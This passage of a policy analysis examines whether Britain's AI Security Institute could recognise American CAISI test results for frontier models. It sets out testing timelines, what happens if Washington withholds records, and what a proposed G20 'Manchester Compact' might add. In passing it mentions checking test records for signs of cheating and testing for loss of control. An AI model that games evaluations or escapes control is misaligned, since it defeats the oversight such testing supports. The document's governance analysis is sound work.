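In the two days set aside for testing cyber attacks, AISI would read the test records for signs of cheating and repeat a few of CAISI's tasks with the same settings. It might also add one task on a British system. If its scores fell within the expected range, it would accept the rest of CAISI's results.

If AISI couldn't start until CAISI had finished, separate tests would take 48 days, and recognition would cut this by 14 days, to 34. If both institutes started on the same day, separate tests would take only 30 days, the time AISI needs for its own work. With recognition, AISI could test for loss of control and examine the safeguards while it waited for CAISI's records on day 18, then spend four days checking them. It would finish on day 22, eight days sooner.

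Starting both countries' tests at the same time would save 18 days, even if neither country recognised the other's results. A developer that mainly wants a quick launch therefore has more to gain from giving AISI early access than from the recognition clause. The clause would be more valuable to AISI, whose workload would fall by almost half, and to the engineers who have to support both testing teams.

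Recognition can also fail if AISI's cyber sample gives a very different result from CAISI's. AISI might then have to run the whole cyber test, which would add 10 days and push the finish to day 32, two days later than if it had ignored the American test. On these figures, recognition would still save time on average unless AISI had to run the whole test in more than 80% of cases.

#### If Washington withholds the results

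If CAISI refused on day 18 to release its records, AISI would have to start its own cyber and biological tests that day and would finish on day 36, six days later than a purely British test. The Act could avoid this delay by requiring the developer, before testing began, to produce CAISI's written consent to share the records. Without that consent, AISI would plan a full test from the first day.

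The developer might be able to supply its own logs of CAISI's sessions and any feedback it had received. But CAISI may have insisted on switching logging off, and US law could prevent the developer from passing on anything classified. AISI should use such material to guide its own test, not to replace it. A list of private American evaluators would give the developer another way to meet the British requirement.

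The hardest case is when Washington withholds the results and also stops AISI from testing the model, as it did informally during the September 2026 hold. Recognition would then be useless, because AISI could neither use the American results nor produce its own. Under the Act, the developer could not sell the new model in Britain until AISI received the results or could test the model itself, though it could go on selling the old one. An access deal like the Data Access Agreement should therefore cover test records as well as models.

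Britain could avoid this deadlock with a clause that automatically accepted an American clearance whenever the records were missing, but that would be a bad rule. It would reward the US government for secrecy and apply the weakest evidence requirement to the models Britain knew least about.

### What the Manchester Compact could add

Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails: people must be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong; developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI must serve good purposes and be kept from bad actors. AISI is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency.

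The standards could be the compact's most useful contribution to recognition. If they specified how to run and record a cyber test, Britain could write them into a testing Act, and American evaluators could adopt them without appearing to submit to a British rule. Ships' equipment is the encouraging precedent, since two countries can more easily accept each other's certificates when both apply an international standard. The compact wouldn't need to be a treaty, because a domestic law can give force to a voluntary document, as California's does with federal guidance.

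The guardrail on independent checks is promising but vague. Burnham told MPs that the experts might be "potentially embedded within the AI labs". Government testers working inside a laboratory would see tests as they happened instead of waiting for a report. But "independent experts" could also mean auditors hired by the companies, and the big American developers have already promised the White House that they will hire them. In that case, Washington could sign the compact without changing anything, and Britain would learn little about what the models can do.

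Neither guardrail would by itself give AISI the underlying results or a right to reopen a case. AISI would still need an agreement with the US government or the developer, backed by a British law, to get either.

Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. The usual question is whether Britain should accept foreign test results, but a dozen governments without testers of their own might accept AISI's. A developer would then have a commercial reason to let AISI test its model early, since one British test could open several markets. That would be a stronger incentive than access to the British market alone, but only if those countries had requirements that the test could satisfy.

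The timetable is tight for such an ambitious agreement. The leaders will meet on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026), and G20 declarations need consensus. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies as obstacles.

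Waiting for the compact would also leave Britain with less to offer in the negotiations. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, which would let Parliament build on a common standard instead of inventing one. But without a testing duty, Britain couldn't offer to waive part of one in return for American records, which is its most obvious concession. It could partly make up for this by publishing a draft duty with a recognition clause before the summit.

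A narrower agreement might also come sooner. AISI, CAISI and a few other institutes could settle how to run a cyber test, what records to keep and how quickly to share them, without waiting for 20 governments to agree on broader AI policy. Such an agreement would do more for the recognition of test results than a declaration that promised independent checks without defining them.
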